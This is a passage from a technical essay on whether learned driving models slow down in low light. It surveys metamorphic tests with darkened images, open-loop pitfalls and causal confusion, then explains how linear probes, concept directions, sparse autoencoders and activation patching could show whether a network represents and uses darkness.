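The same results can pass or fail under other specifications. If a car should always drive slower in the dark, DiffusionDriveV2 and Alpamayo-1.5 comply, though Alpamayo-1.5 slows too little for a passenger to notice, and the three models that sped up fail. If a car should drive the same as long as it still detects every relevant object, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 come closest to complying, at least in average speed. However, the separate detector found the pedestrians, and it is unknown whether the driving models did too.

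The experiment doesn't measure how far away a model can reliably recognise a pedestrian in the darkened picture, which the seeing-distance rule requires. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car at 8 m/s needs 9.3 m to stop. If a model can still reliably recognise a pedestrian at 10 m, it may keep that speed, and DiffusionDriveV2's reduction was unnecessary; otherwise it has to slow down. The rule sets only an upper limit on speed, so DiffusionDrive, with its short plans, might speed up by 37% and still comply.

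Three of the six models drove faster when the picture was darker. That counts against them whichever specification is correct, because none of these specifications justifies speeding up for that reason.

### Older tests with opposite pass marks

Researchers have tested driving networks with edited images since at least 2017. The method, called metamorphic testing, checks whether a network's output changes as it should when the image changes. It is useful because people can often say how the steering angle or speed should change, even though nobody can say exactly what value is correct for a given photograph.

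In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues made road images brighter or darker by adding a constant to every pixel, and also added fog and rain. They assumed that a car should behave similarly under different lighting, and found thousands of violations in three leading networks from Udacity's self-driving contest. *DeepRoad* (2018) kept the assumption but replaced the simple filters with a network that turns images of sunny roads into rainy or snowy ones. Both papers tested steering, where the assumption is sensible because a road bends the same way in any light, but it is doubtful when applied to speed.

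Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, did the reverse. They took their rule from German driving advice, which tells people to drive more slowly at night because they cannot see as far ahead. An image-translation network turned 942 road images into night scenes, and three driving networks predicted a speed for each original and for its night version. The results show how often the predicted speed fell:

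| Network | Slowed at all | Slowed by at least 10% | Slowed by at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| VGG16 | 71% | 31% | 8% |
| ResNet101 | 76% | 73% | 38% |

All three systems had learned from the same recordings, and their average speed errors on ordinary test images were nearly equal, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing among them. Yet one almost never slowed for a night scene, and another did so three times in four. This would be expected if low-light caution has little effect on the training loss, because incidental details of architecture and training would then determine whether a system slows in low light.

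These simple networks predicted a speed from one image, without the car's current speed as an input, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The choice of pass criterion matters more, because ResNet101 does best by the German rule and, for the same reason, would do badly if the test assumed that light should make no difference.

People sometimes find it acceptable for a driving network not to slow down at night or in snow. Deng and colleagues asked about 60 drivers, recruited online, to rate VGG16's predictions on a seven-point scale from unreasonable to reasonable. Predictions that broke the night rule scored about 5 on average, so the raters mostly accepted not slowing down. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract test rules from German and Californian traffic regulations. The possible edits included night, and the expected responses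 included slowing. The six networks tested broke the rules in 9 to 28% of test cases, counting all kinds of edit together. In one of those cases, the scene turned snowy and the network held its speed, but the human raters saw nothing wrong.

### A filter is not a night, and a plan is not a drive

The filter in Yang and colleagues' test darkens near and far objects equally. It does not reproduce the short reach of headlights, the glare of oncoming lamps or motion blur. The test shows how a model reacts to a darker image, but a model that ignores the darkening could still respond properly when it cannot see as far. Yang and colleagues plan to switch to captured or physically rendered lighting, and *DarkDriving* (2026) already provides matched day and night recordings of the same road.

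Their test is also open-loop, meaning the model's plan is never carried out. Such tests are inexpensive, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that they never expose a model to the consequences of its own actions. This can matter a great deal for speed, because the speed a model chooses now is one of its inputs a moment later.

The two-weight network shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Given a dark scene and a current speed of 15 m/s, it learned to output 12 m/s, which an open-loop test would record as a 20% reduction. In a closed-loop test, the car slows to 12 m/s, and the network receives 12 as its current speed and outputs 9.8. The next output is 8.1, and the car keeps slowing until it settles at 3.3 m/s, about 12 km/h. In daylight the same network holds 15 m/s indefinitely. The open-loop test would therefore suggest moderate caution in a car that slows to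 a crawl on every dark road. A real model has many more inputs that might prevent this, but an open-loop percentage cannot show whether they do. The 8% and the 37% in the Wisconsin test might be smaller or larger on the road.

Open-loop results have some value. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models in both open and closed loop, and the one with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop, though the researchers still consider closed-loop testing essential. At least one closed-loop test includes the rule that a car should slow down when day changes to night. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) applied it to InterFuser, a model that uses cameras and lidar, in the driving simulator CARLA. But the test was meant to find scenes in which a retrained version of InterFuser behaved differently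 from the original, and the main results combine night with four other reasons for slowing, such as rain and pedestrians, so they don't show how fast either version drives in the dark.

Simulators have faults too. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, in Bench2Drive, the usual closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, the controller that carries out the model's plan sometimes overrides it and steers toward the next target point on the route.

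### Why imitation may not teach caution

Learned driving systems may not slow down in the dark partly because doing so barely reduces their training error. Suppose that one recorded moment in ten is dark, that drivers average 15 m/s by day and 14 m/s at night, and that individual speeds vary around those averages for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 2 m/s. A network that ignores the light does best by always predicting 14.9 m/s, which gives an average squared error of 4.09. A network that has learned the difference between day and night has an error of 4.00, only about 2% lower, and other improvements may be easier to learn. If drivers don't slow down at all at night, as the Swedish traffic counts suggest, learning to slow down wouldn't reduce the error, and a model that holds its speed is imitating them correctly.

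*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a recorded demonstration shows only one behaviour per situation, although several may be valid and these differ mostly in speed. A night recording contains the speed one driver chose, but not the speed the same driver would have chosen there at noon. Comparing the two would teach a network how light affects the choice of speed.

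A car's own speed predicts its motion over the next few seconds so well that a driving model may hardly need its cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* with an end-to-end model called VAD. With normal images, VAD's planned positions were on average 0.37 m from where the human driver went. The error rose only to 0.46 m when the images were blank and VAD could detect nothing in them. When the researchers kept the normal images but halved the speed reported to the model, the error rose to 3.19 m. A small network with no cameras had an error of 0.35 m, slightly lower than VAD's.

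The model plans almost normally with blank images mainly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually correct. Its plans did cross the kerb more often with blank images (3.7% against 2.5%) and hit more obstacles. Li and colleagues also tested simulated fog, glare, rain and snow, with errors of 0.44 to 0.45 m, but not darkness. Still, it would be surprising if a model that plans almost normally without images became more careful because they were dim.

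This shortcut could explain why a model keeps its speed in the dark, but not why one speeds up. DiffusionDrive and LTF also receive the car's speed, but darkening the image changed their plans considerably, so they must be using the image for something.

A learned driving system may use the information in an image differently from a human driver. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network is trained to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly, the network learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian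 ahead, and it drives better despite having less information. Some researchers call this the latching problem, according to *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025).

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that shows the same effect with a car's recent path instead of its dashboard. One network saw where its car had recently been, and an otherwise identical one did not. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when the two drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that can work with many different subsets of its inputs. Recordings alone were not enough to identify the right subset, so they found it by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in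 selected situations.

A network could make the same mistake in many ways in low light. For example, it might slow at night because the brake lights of the car in front stand out against the dark. It would then look cautious in traffic but not slow down on an empty country road, where caution is needed most.

The speeding up may have a similar origin. Drivers in recordings slow down mostly for things they can see, such as a queue, a red light or somebody at the kerb. A network that has learned to slow for visible things, and detects fewer of them in a darkened image, will plan as if the road were clear. Failing to detect the pedestrian cannot be the whole cause, since erasing that person changed the median planned distance by at most 0.08 m, but the darkening also dims every vehicle, signal and kerb in the scene. Alternatively, the dark images in the training data may have come from emptier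 roads, where people drove faster, and the network may have learned to associate darkness with speed. Only in this second case does the network respond to darkness itself, and it does so by speeding up instead of slowing down. Both explanations lead to the same plan, and Yang and colleagues' measurements do not distinguish between them.

Some driving models now write out reasons for what they do, but those reasons are not a reliable guide to their behaviour. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four such models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, before the models planned a path. One kind of edit replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one about a clear road. Changes of meaning like this moved the planned path far less than blanking the cameras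 did. A model that writes "it is dark, so I will slow down" may therefore be slowing for another reason, or not slowing at all.

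## How can one tell whether a network represents low light?

Yang and colleagues found that darkened images changed the plans of all six models, but their test could not show whether any of the networks has a feature that represents darkness. To find out, researchers record a network's activations on bright and dark images and look for a pattern that changes with the light level.

### Matched images of day and night

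The choice of images determines what such a search can find. If a researcher compares a thousand day images with a thousand night images from ordinary recordings and finds an activation that is high at night, it may respond to the light or to anything else that changes after sunset. *nuScenes* (2019), which describes the public recordings that Yang and colleagues used, reports that the night scenes contain very few objects. An activation that responds to empty roads would therefore look like a detector of darkness. Night images also contain lens flare from street lamps and headlights, which is one reason *R-AGNO-RPN* (2020), a study of object detection, leaves them out. Day and night recordings also differ in where they were made. *PreSight* (2024), which split the nuScenes recordings by city district, moved 32 of the 99 night scenes from one Singapore district into the training set to balance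 day and night.

Counterfactual pairs avoid these problems, but good ones are hard to get. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves the street lamps off. Pairing day and night recordings by GPS position gives real night images, but the camera positions can be metres apart and the traffic is different.

*DarkDriving* describes a more careful method for pairing day and night images. Researchers from Chang'an University and Cleveland State University used a closed test field of 69 acres (28 hectares), where they could park other cars in fixed places. They drove a car manually along a route and recorded its position and speed. The car then followed this recording by itself, once by day and once by night. Software matched each daytime image with the night image taken from the nearest camera position and kept the pair only if the two positions were at most 5 cm apart. This produced 13,811 pairs. Four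 people then removed unsuitable pairs, such as those in which a passing vehicle appeared in only one image, leaving 9,538.

The night images cover 12 lighting conditions, with street lamps on both sides of the road, on one side or on neither, and with different lights on the parked cars. Without this variety, a network that detects headlights could be mistaken for one that detects darkness. The conditions were still easier than those of a real night drive, because the car travelled at about 9 mph (14 km/h), partly to avoid motion blur, and the camera took fewer frames per second at night so that it could expose each one for longer. The researchers labelled only cars, so the pairs are better suited to finding a response to light than a response to hidden pedestrians.

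*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* describes a collection of 35,000 road images with five grades of light: daytime, three stages of twilight, and night. A researcher can use these grades to check whether a candidate activation rises steadily as the light fades or jumps when the street lamps come on.

### Reading darkness with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. For the activations h₁ to hₙ of one layer, it computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

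s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

probability of darkness = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 means 50%, and a sum of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the probe's output fits the day and night labels, while the driving network stays fixed. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier could learn to detect darkness from any sufficiently complete record of the image, so its success would be little evidence that the network represents low light.

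Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, applied probes to small models that interpret traffic images. They generated counterfactual scenes in a simulator, for example with and without a pedestrian ahead. To discount lucky guesses, they corrected the accuracy for chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

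With equal numbers of day and night images, chance accuracy is 50%, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8 after correcting for chance. This correction matters in unbalanced data because, if only one image in ten is dark, a probe that always outputs "day" is also right 90% of the time.

A high score for darkness is still weak evidence, because almost any network can preserve average brightness. In an untrained network with random weights and units that replace negative totals with zero, making every pixel ten times darker makes every activation ten times smaller. A probe can then distinguish the two images using a single activation that is usually positive, although the network has learned nothing. Many real networks rescale their activations between layers, which can remove this signal, but a probe could still use differences in noise, colour and contrast between night and day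 images.

The risk is greatest in the network's earliest layers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output in nine image-recognition networks. For the first layer, the decoder recovered nearly all the variation in the image, so a probe there mostly measures the image itself. In seven of the nine networks, the share of a layer's input that could be recovered fell to between 10 and 40% by the last layer that combines neighbouring pixels. A probe that succeeds late in the network is more informative, though a single quantity such as brightness could easily be part of what remains.

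A probe's failure doesn't prove that the network lacks the information either. Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged the activations over the whole image, and in the image-processing part of the models their probes could hardly detect which of a truck's two indicators was on. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, the probe for one model reached a corrected accuracy of about 85% with the truck 5 m away. Averaging over the whole image is fine for overall brightness, but it could hide the more useful fact that the road is bright near the car and black beyond the headlights.

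### Controls for the probe

The basic control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Only the difference between the two scores can be due to training, and that difference can be tiny. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network that designs molecules and 0.581 on an untrained one.

Training made a larger difference in Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt's *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026). They probed the network DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position with the trained network and 33% with an untrained one. But the untrained score doubled to 66% when the researchers tuned the probe's settings to the data. Overall brightness is a simpler property than position, so a probe for brightness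 might score even higher on an untrained driving network.

Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse and found that the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained network's activations and 2% in the untrained network's. This reverse test shows whether a property is prominent in the network or merely recoverable from it, which an ordinary probe does not show. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel, so low light might explain much of the variation even in an untrained network. The trained network's figure therefore needs to be compared with the untrained network's here too.

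A probe also needs to be tested in places it has not seen, because it may have learned only that a certain lamp at a certain junction is on. Theodoridis and colleagues mostly trained their probes on eight simulated towns, chose the settings on a ninth and tested on a tenth. The standard split of the *DarkDriving* images is unsuitable for this because it divides each drive at random, so a test image may come from almost the same spot as a training image. A researcher probing for darkness would have to hold out whole routes, and preferably test on public roads as well. Accuracy can drop a lot in such a test. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them in another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

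The remaining control separates darkness from a short seeing distance. Four scenes are enough to show the difference:

| Scene | Light | Seeing distance | Correct output of a darkness probe | Correct output of a short-view probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road at noon | bright | long | no | no |
| Dense fog at noon | bright | short | no | yes |
| Street with good lamps at midnight | dim | long | yes | no |
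| Unlit road at midnight | dark | short | yes | yes |

A probe trained only on clear noons and unlit midnights could have learned to detect either darkness or a short view, because the two always occur together in those scenes. They can be separated by testing the probe on daytime fog, where the view is short without darkness, and on well-lit streets at night, where the view is longer. If the seeing-distance rule is the right specification, the short-view probe is the one that matters, and a network could pass the darkness test perfectly without representing a short view.

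The labels for seeing distance have to come from measurements on the system under study, because two systems can perform differently on the same images. In *DarkDriving*, for example, a standard object detector scored 0.316 out of 1 on the night images. After further training on the daytime images, its score on the night images fell to 0.166.

Probing for a pedestrian at increasing distances could provide such measurements. Theodoridis and colleagues used six distances from 5 to 50 m. In the later layers of the models' image-processing part, the probes were nearly perfect up to 20 m and less accurate beyond. The researchers avoided night scenes for pedestrians, but the same procedure on matched day and night scenes would show how much darkness shortens the distance at which a pedestrian can be detected from the activations. That would come closer to measuring seeing distance than any probe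 for darkness.

### Why heatmaps fail for darkness

A heatmap colours the pixels that most influenced a network's output. The simplest method scores each pixel by multiplying its value by the amount the output would change per unit change in that pixel. A more elaborate method divides the output among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among the units in the previous layer, and so on back to the image. Heatmaps work well for local features, so if a car stops for a red light, the lamp should stand out.

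Darkness is spread over the whole picture, and the simple heatmap can be badly misleading about it. For example, a network might take four pixels as input and set the speed, in m/s, to 10 plus 10 times their average brightness. If three pixels show black road with a value of 0 and the fourth shows a street lamp with a value of 0.8, the average is 0.2 and the speed is 12 m/s. Each pixel contributes 2.5 times its value, so the lamp contributes 2 m/s and the black pixels contribute nothing. The heatmap marks only the lamp, although the speed is low because the other three pixels are black. If all four had a value of 0.8, the speed would be 18 m/s.

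Comparing the image with a bright reference image corrects this. Each black pixel then accounts for a 2 m/s reduction and the lamp for none. But a real image has at least a million pixels, and the effect of darkness would appear as a faint tint over nearly all of them. A viewer could not tell whether the tint meant darkness, fog or low contrast.

Motzkus and Bernhard noted in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of driving models, that heatmaps display properties such as lighting and weather poorly. The design of a network can also create false patterns in a heatmap. In one of their models, the way the image layers overlap produced high values in the centre of the image that could mask the real signal. The road ahead is usually in the centre, so such a heatmap could look convincing even though the network's design produced the pattern.

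### Concept directions

One can treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are activations. If dark scenes lie consistently to one side of bright ones, a single direction in this space may stand for darkness. The easiest way to find it is to average the activations over the dark images, average them over the bright images, and subtract:

d = (mean of h over dark images) − (mean of h over bright images)

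A new image's score, h · d / ‖d‖, measures how far its activations h lie along the direction d. A probe's weights also define a direction, but it may differ from d. The probe is trained to separate the two sets as well as possible, and it may use activations unrelated to darkness to cancel out noise.

A small example shows why the day and night images have to match. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 in daylight and 5 at night, and the second counts the vehicles in view. A busy street with six vehicles gives (1, 6) by day and (5, 6) by night, and an empty road gives (1, 0) and (5, 0). With all four images, the night average minus the day average is (4, 0), which reflects only darkness. If the researcher has only the busy street by day and the empty road by night, the difference is (4, −6), which points more toward "no traffic" than toward darkness. On this direction, an empty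 road at noon scores 0.6 and a busy street at midnight scores −2.2, so the empty road at noon counts as darker.

Directions from different sets of examples should also resemble each other if they represent the same concept. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the directions for "a pedestrian is present" and "a traffic barrel is present". These were generally more alike than directions for unrelated concepts, although much less so in one model. They then tested the pedestrian probes, which they had trained on simulated images, on real photographs of pedestrians about 5 m away. The probes were right 82 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The same checks would suit low light. A direction from images of unlit country roads should resemble one from images of dusk or a tunnel. If the two are almost unrelated, the network probably has no general representation of darkness.

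### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Probes and concept directions find only what a researcher has thought to look for. A researcher can examine a layer's neurons one by one without choosing a feature in advance, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks tend to learn more features than a layer has neurons, so some features have to share neurons. Sharing does little harm when those features rarely occur together.

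A layer with two neurons can represent three things by giving each its own direction. For example, darkness might produce the activations (1, 0), a red light (0, 1) and a pedestrian (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to darkness and pedestrians, and the second to red lights and pedestrians, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature values z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild the activations as ĥ:

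z = top-k [ ReLU( E(h − m) + c ) ]

ĥ = Dz + m

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

E and D are tables of weights, m is a typical activation and c is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The top-k step then keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that each scene is represented by a few features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the top-k step with a penalty, a second term in the loss that grows with the feature values and so discourages the use of many features at once.

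In the example, let the autoencoder have three features with the correct directions, let m and c be zero, and allow one active feature at a time. The encoder multiplies the activations by each direction in turn:

| Scene | Activations | Encoder values (darkness, red light, pedestrian) | Feature kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark road | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | darkness, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
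| Red light by day | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | red light, 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Pedestrian by day | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | pedestrian, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Dark road with a faint pedestrian | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.3, 0.4, 1.1 | darkness, 1.3 | (1.3, 0) | 0.16 |

On the dark road, the encoder also gives the pedestrian feature a value of 0.6, because the two directions overlap. Without the limit, the decoder would add that in and produce (1.36, 0.48), with an error of 0.36. The limit removes this false pedestrian, but in the last row it also removes a real one, leaving the error of 0.16 as the only sign of that person. Autoencoders for real networks therefore allow more features at once. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, allowed 24 features out of 384 at once for a driving planner.

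The method also assumes that the description with the fewest features is the right one. A dim road (at strength 0.6) with a red light (at 0.8) produces exactly the same activations as the pedestrian by day, so the autoencoder would output the pedestrian feature. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of neurons, but a low reconstruction error does not rule them out.

### How a feature gets its label

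Training yields numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher sorts a large set of images by how strongly the feature activates on them and writes down what the top images have in common. If they all show unlit roads, the label might be "darkness".

Some features never activate, so they cannot be labelled. In the autoencoders that Motzkus and Bernhard trained on a driving model, the share of such features ranged from zero to 24%. Features that rarely activate are a greater concern for low light. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of one analysis because each activated in fewer than 0.5% of scenes. That cut-off is sensible for the statistics they wanted, but if a company's recordings contained very few unlit roads, it could exclude the feature that represents them.

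A feature may also have memorised a scene. Driving recordings contain many nearly identical frames, so the ten dark images that activate a feature most strongly may all come from one drive down one street. The feature might then represent that street and not activate on any other unlit road. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that this becomes more likely as the number of features grows. To detect it, they trained probes to identify which recording a frame came from using the feature values, and lowered an autoencoder's score if the probes succeeded.

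One idea can also be split across several features. Motzkus and Bernhard found many features for "a car ahead" that differed by the car's distance, type and colour. Darkness might similarly split into dusk, lamp-lit streets and unlit roads, and an engineer who found only the feature for dusk would underestimate how much the network represents. Adding features can make this worse. The correlation between each of the car's own measurements, such as its speed, and the single feature that best matched it averaged 0.85 with 256 features and 0.76 to 0.80 with 1,024.

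The top ten images also show only what a feature responds to most strongly. A feature that peaks on unlit roads may respond more weakly to tree shadows at noon, and those images would not show it. Matched pairs test the label more fairly. A darkness feature should respond more strongly to the night image in nearly every *DarkDriving* pair, whichever lamps are on, and should stay low in daytime fog. Gagvani and colleagues similarly tested their features on edited images, but they edited traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, not the lighting.

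### Darkness that the network represents but does not use

Even a feature that passes all these tests may have no effect on how the car drives. Suppose one activation is exactly 1 in the dark and 0 in daylight, but the weight connecting it to the planned speed is zero. A probe could read the activation perfectly, its direction would separate dark from daylight, and an autoencoder could give it its own feature, but the activation would not make the car slow down in the dark.

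A network might contain such an activation for ordinary reasons. Information about darkness could help it recognise a pedestrian as a pale shape against a black background, without any link to speed. The information may also be left over from earlier training. Gagvani and colleagues built their planner on an image network already trained on other pictures and kept its weights fixed, so training on driving could not remove unneeded information from it.

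Theodoridis and colleagues found a case in which a model encoded information but did not use it. They showed InternVL3.5 a truck 5 m away and asked which of the truck's indicators was on. A probe on the model's last layer was almost always right, while the model's own answers were close to chance. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the probe cannot find the information either. Motzkus and Bernhard likewise found that, in a driving model, the most active features in a scene were often not the ones that contributed most to the chosen path.

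AutoVLA, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, kept almost the same average speed when the images went dark. It might not represent darkness at all, or it might represent darkness without using it. Alternatively, one part of the network might lower the speed in the dark while another raises it because fewer obstacles are visible, so that the two effects cancel out. A probe could rule out the first explanation only with good controls, and it could not distinguish between the other two.

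## How can one show that this representation changes the car's speed?

A researcher who can read darkness from a network still has to test whether the network uses it, by changing the suspected feature while the network runs, holding everything else fixed, and measuring the planned speed. If the speed changes, the feature can influence it. If the speed stays the same, the feature may be unused, or another part of the network may have compensated.

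### Copying a value from day into night

The usual form of this test is activation patching, in which the new value comes from another run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one group of activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", that group carries information about the landmark. Both inputs are English phrases about a building's location, so the activations that handle grammar are much the same in both runs, and patching them changes little.

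For a car, the two inputs would show the same scene by day and in the dark. In an invented example, a driving network plans 14 m/s by day and 11 m/s in the dark, and one of its features has a value of 1 in the day scene and 5 in the dark one. The researcher runs the network on the dark image, sets this feature to 1 and lets the later layers compute the plan. The planned speed rises to 13 m/s. The feature's share of the slowing is

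share = (patched speed − dark speed) / (day speed − dark speed) = (13 − 11) / (14 − 11) = 2/3

The other third reaches the plan by another route, perhaps through a feature for faded lane markings. The same invented network might give these results in a full test:

| Scene | Edit | Planned speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Day | none | 14 |
| Dark | none | 11 |
| Dark | darkness feature set to its day value | 13 |
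| Day | darkness feature set to its dark value | 12.5 |
| Dark | a random feature changed by the same amount | 11.1 |

Shares from different layers don't add up to a meaningful total. An early darkness feature might act entirely through a later feature that lowers the speed. Patching either one would then restore the same 2 m/s, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole effect.

### Why the test has to run in both directions

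In the table, removing the darkness feature from the dark scene raises the car's speed by 2 m/s, but inserting it into the day scene lowers the speed by only 1.5 m/s. The two numbers would be equal if the feature's effect added to the others, so the effect must depend on what else the network has detected.

Heimersheim and Nanda give two extreme cases that also apply to driving. Suppose a network has one feature for darkness and another for faded markings, both active in the dark scene and inactive in the day scene.

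| When the network slows from 14 to 11 m/s | Dark scene, darkness feature set to its day value | Day scene, darkness feature set to its dark value |
|---|---|---|
| if either feature is active | stays at 11 | falls to 11 |
| only if both features are active | rises to 14 | stays at 14 |

Removing the darkness feature from dark scenes shows whether the slowing depends on it, and inserting it into day scenes shows whether it is enough to cause the slowing. Both tests are needed because removal alone would miss the feature's role in the network where either feature is enough to slow the car, and insertion alone would miss it in the network that needs both.

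### Controls for the edit

Any disturbance of a network may change its output a little, so the effect of the edit needs to be compared with the effects of other edits. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such a comparison in the language model Mistral-7B. At one point, removing the group of features tied to months lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random group left the probability at 86.1%, and removing a group tied to another concept lowered it to 84.7%. A driving experiment could use the same controls by editing random features and features tied to another concept, such as road markings.

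Many driving models also choose their plans partly at random, which can hide a real effect. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) edited Alpamayo-R1, a relative of one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested on darkened images, so that it gave more weight to the parts of the image showing the vehicle ahead. In a check on three scenes, the edit moved the planned path by 0.107 m on average. Two unedited runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices) differed by 3.23 m, about thirty times as much. The researchers could measure the effect only because each edited run used the same seed as its unedited partner. They also required an edit of strength zero to reproduce the original plan exactly.

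In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the edit never changed the reasoning that Alpamayo-R1 writes out before it plans. They checked every call to the edited code and found that the edit had never reached the part of the model that writes this text, so the unchanged text is not evidence that the reasoning was robust.

### Backup routes

A network may also compensate for an edit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 small, an older language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model correctly continues with "Mary". Much of this ability comes from three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The model's internal score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because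 eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

When a researcher turns off the darkness feature in a driving network, a feature for the edge of the headlight beam might act as a backup and keep the speed near 11 m/s. The darkness feature would then look unimportant. Backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a feature that normally causes all 3 m/s of slowing would appear to cause only 0.9 m/s.

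To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each component twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components:

growth = effect after the main components are gone − effect in the intact network

The headlight feature is a backup if removing it doesn't change the speed while the darkness feature is on, but changes it by 2 m/s once the darkness feature is off. In GPT-2 small, this method separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the score to 0.40. The result therefore depended on which heads were removed, and general damage to the network could not explain it.

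The opposite error is also possible, since an edit may change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether edits to a direction in the activations do this. An effect on speed is therefore better evidence when the edit uses values from real matched scenes than when it pushes a feature far beyond its usual range.

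### Features in a one-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues applied feature editing to a planner that receives the image from a single front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The planner turns the motion and the instruction into a list of 384 numbers, and four processing blocks then mix in information from the image. It uses the result to generate 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each would be from a human driver's path, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Its average error on Waymo's public recordings was 1.40 m, slightly lower than that of three comparable planners.

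The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the list as it leaves the last block, and grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. Four clusters emerged:

| Features in cluster | Typical scene |
|---|---|
| 64 | slow or stopped, going straight |
| 36 | slow left turn |
| 34 | fast, going straight |
| 27 | slow right turn |

The route instruction could be identified from the most active cluster in 98.3% of scenes, although the researchers had not used the instruction to form the clusters. In the scenes that most strongly activated the two clusters for going straight, the car's speed was about one standard deviation below average for the slow cluster and one above for the fast cluster. But the planner receives both the route and the past motion as inputs, so it did not have to infer either from the image. The clusters therefore show that the planner's features are orderly,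 but they don't show that it understands the road.

Gagvani and colleagues measured the image's own contribution by combining each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and two past motions, standing still and driving at about 6 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the instruction for 26.1% and the past motion for 24.0%. Interactions involving the image accounted for another 18.5%. The planner clearly uses its camera, but any response to low light can be only part of the image's share of the variation, which also reflects everything else in the picture.

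The researchers then used an image-editing model to change the camera pictures. In one scene, turning a green traffic light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. For each kind of edit, they recorded which features responded, and separately turned those features up to see whether the planner braked harder. If a feature that responds to red lights also makes the car brake, the two tests should agree.

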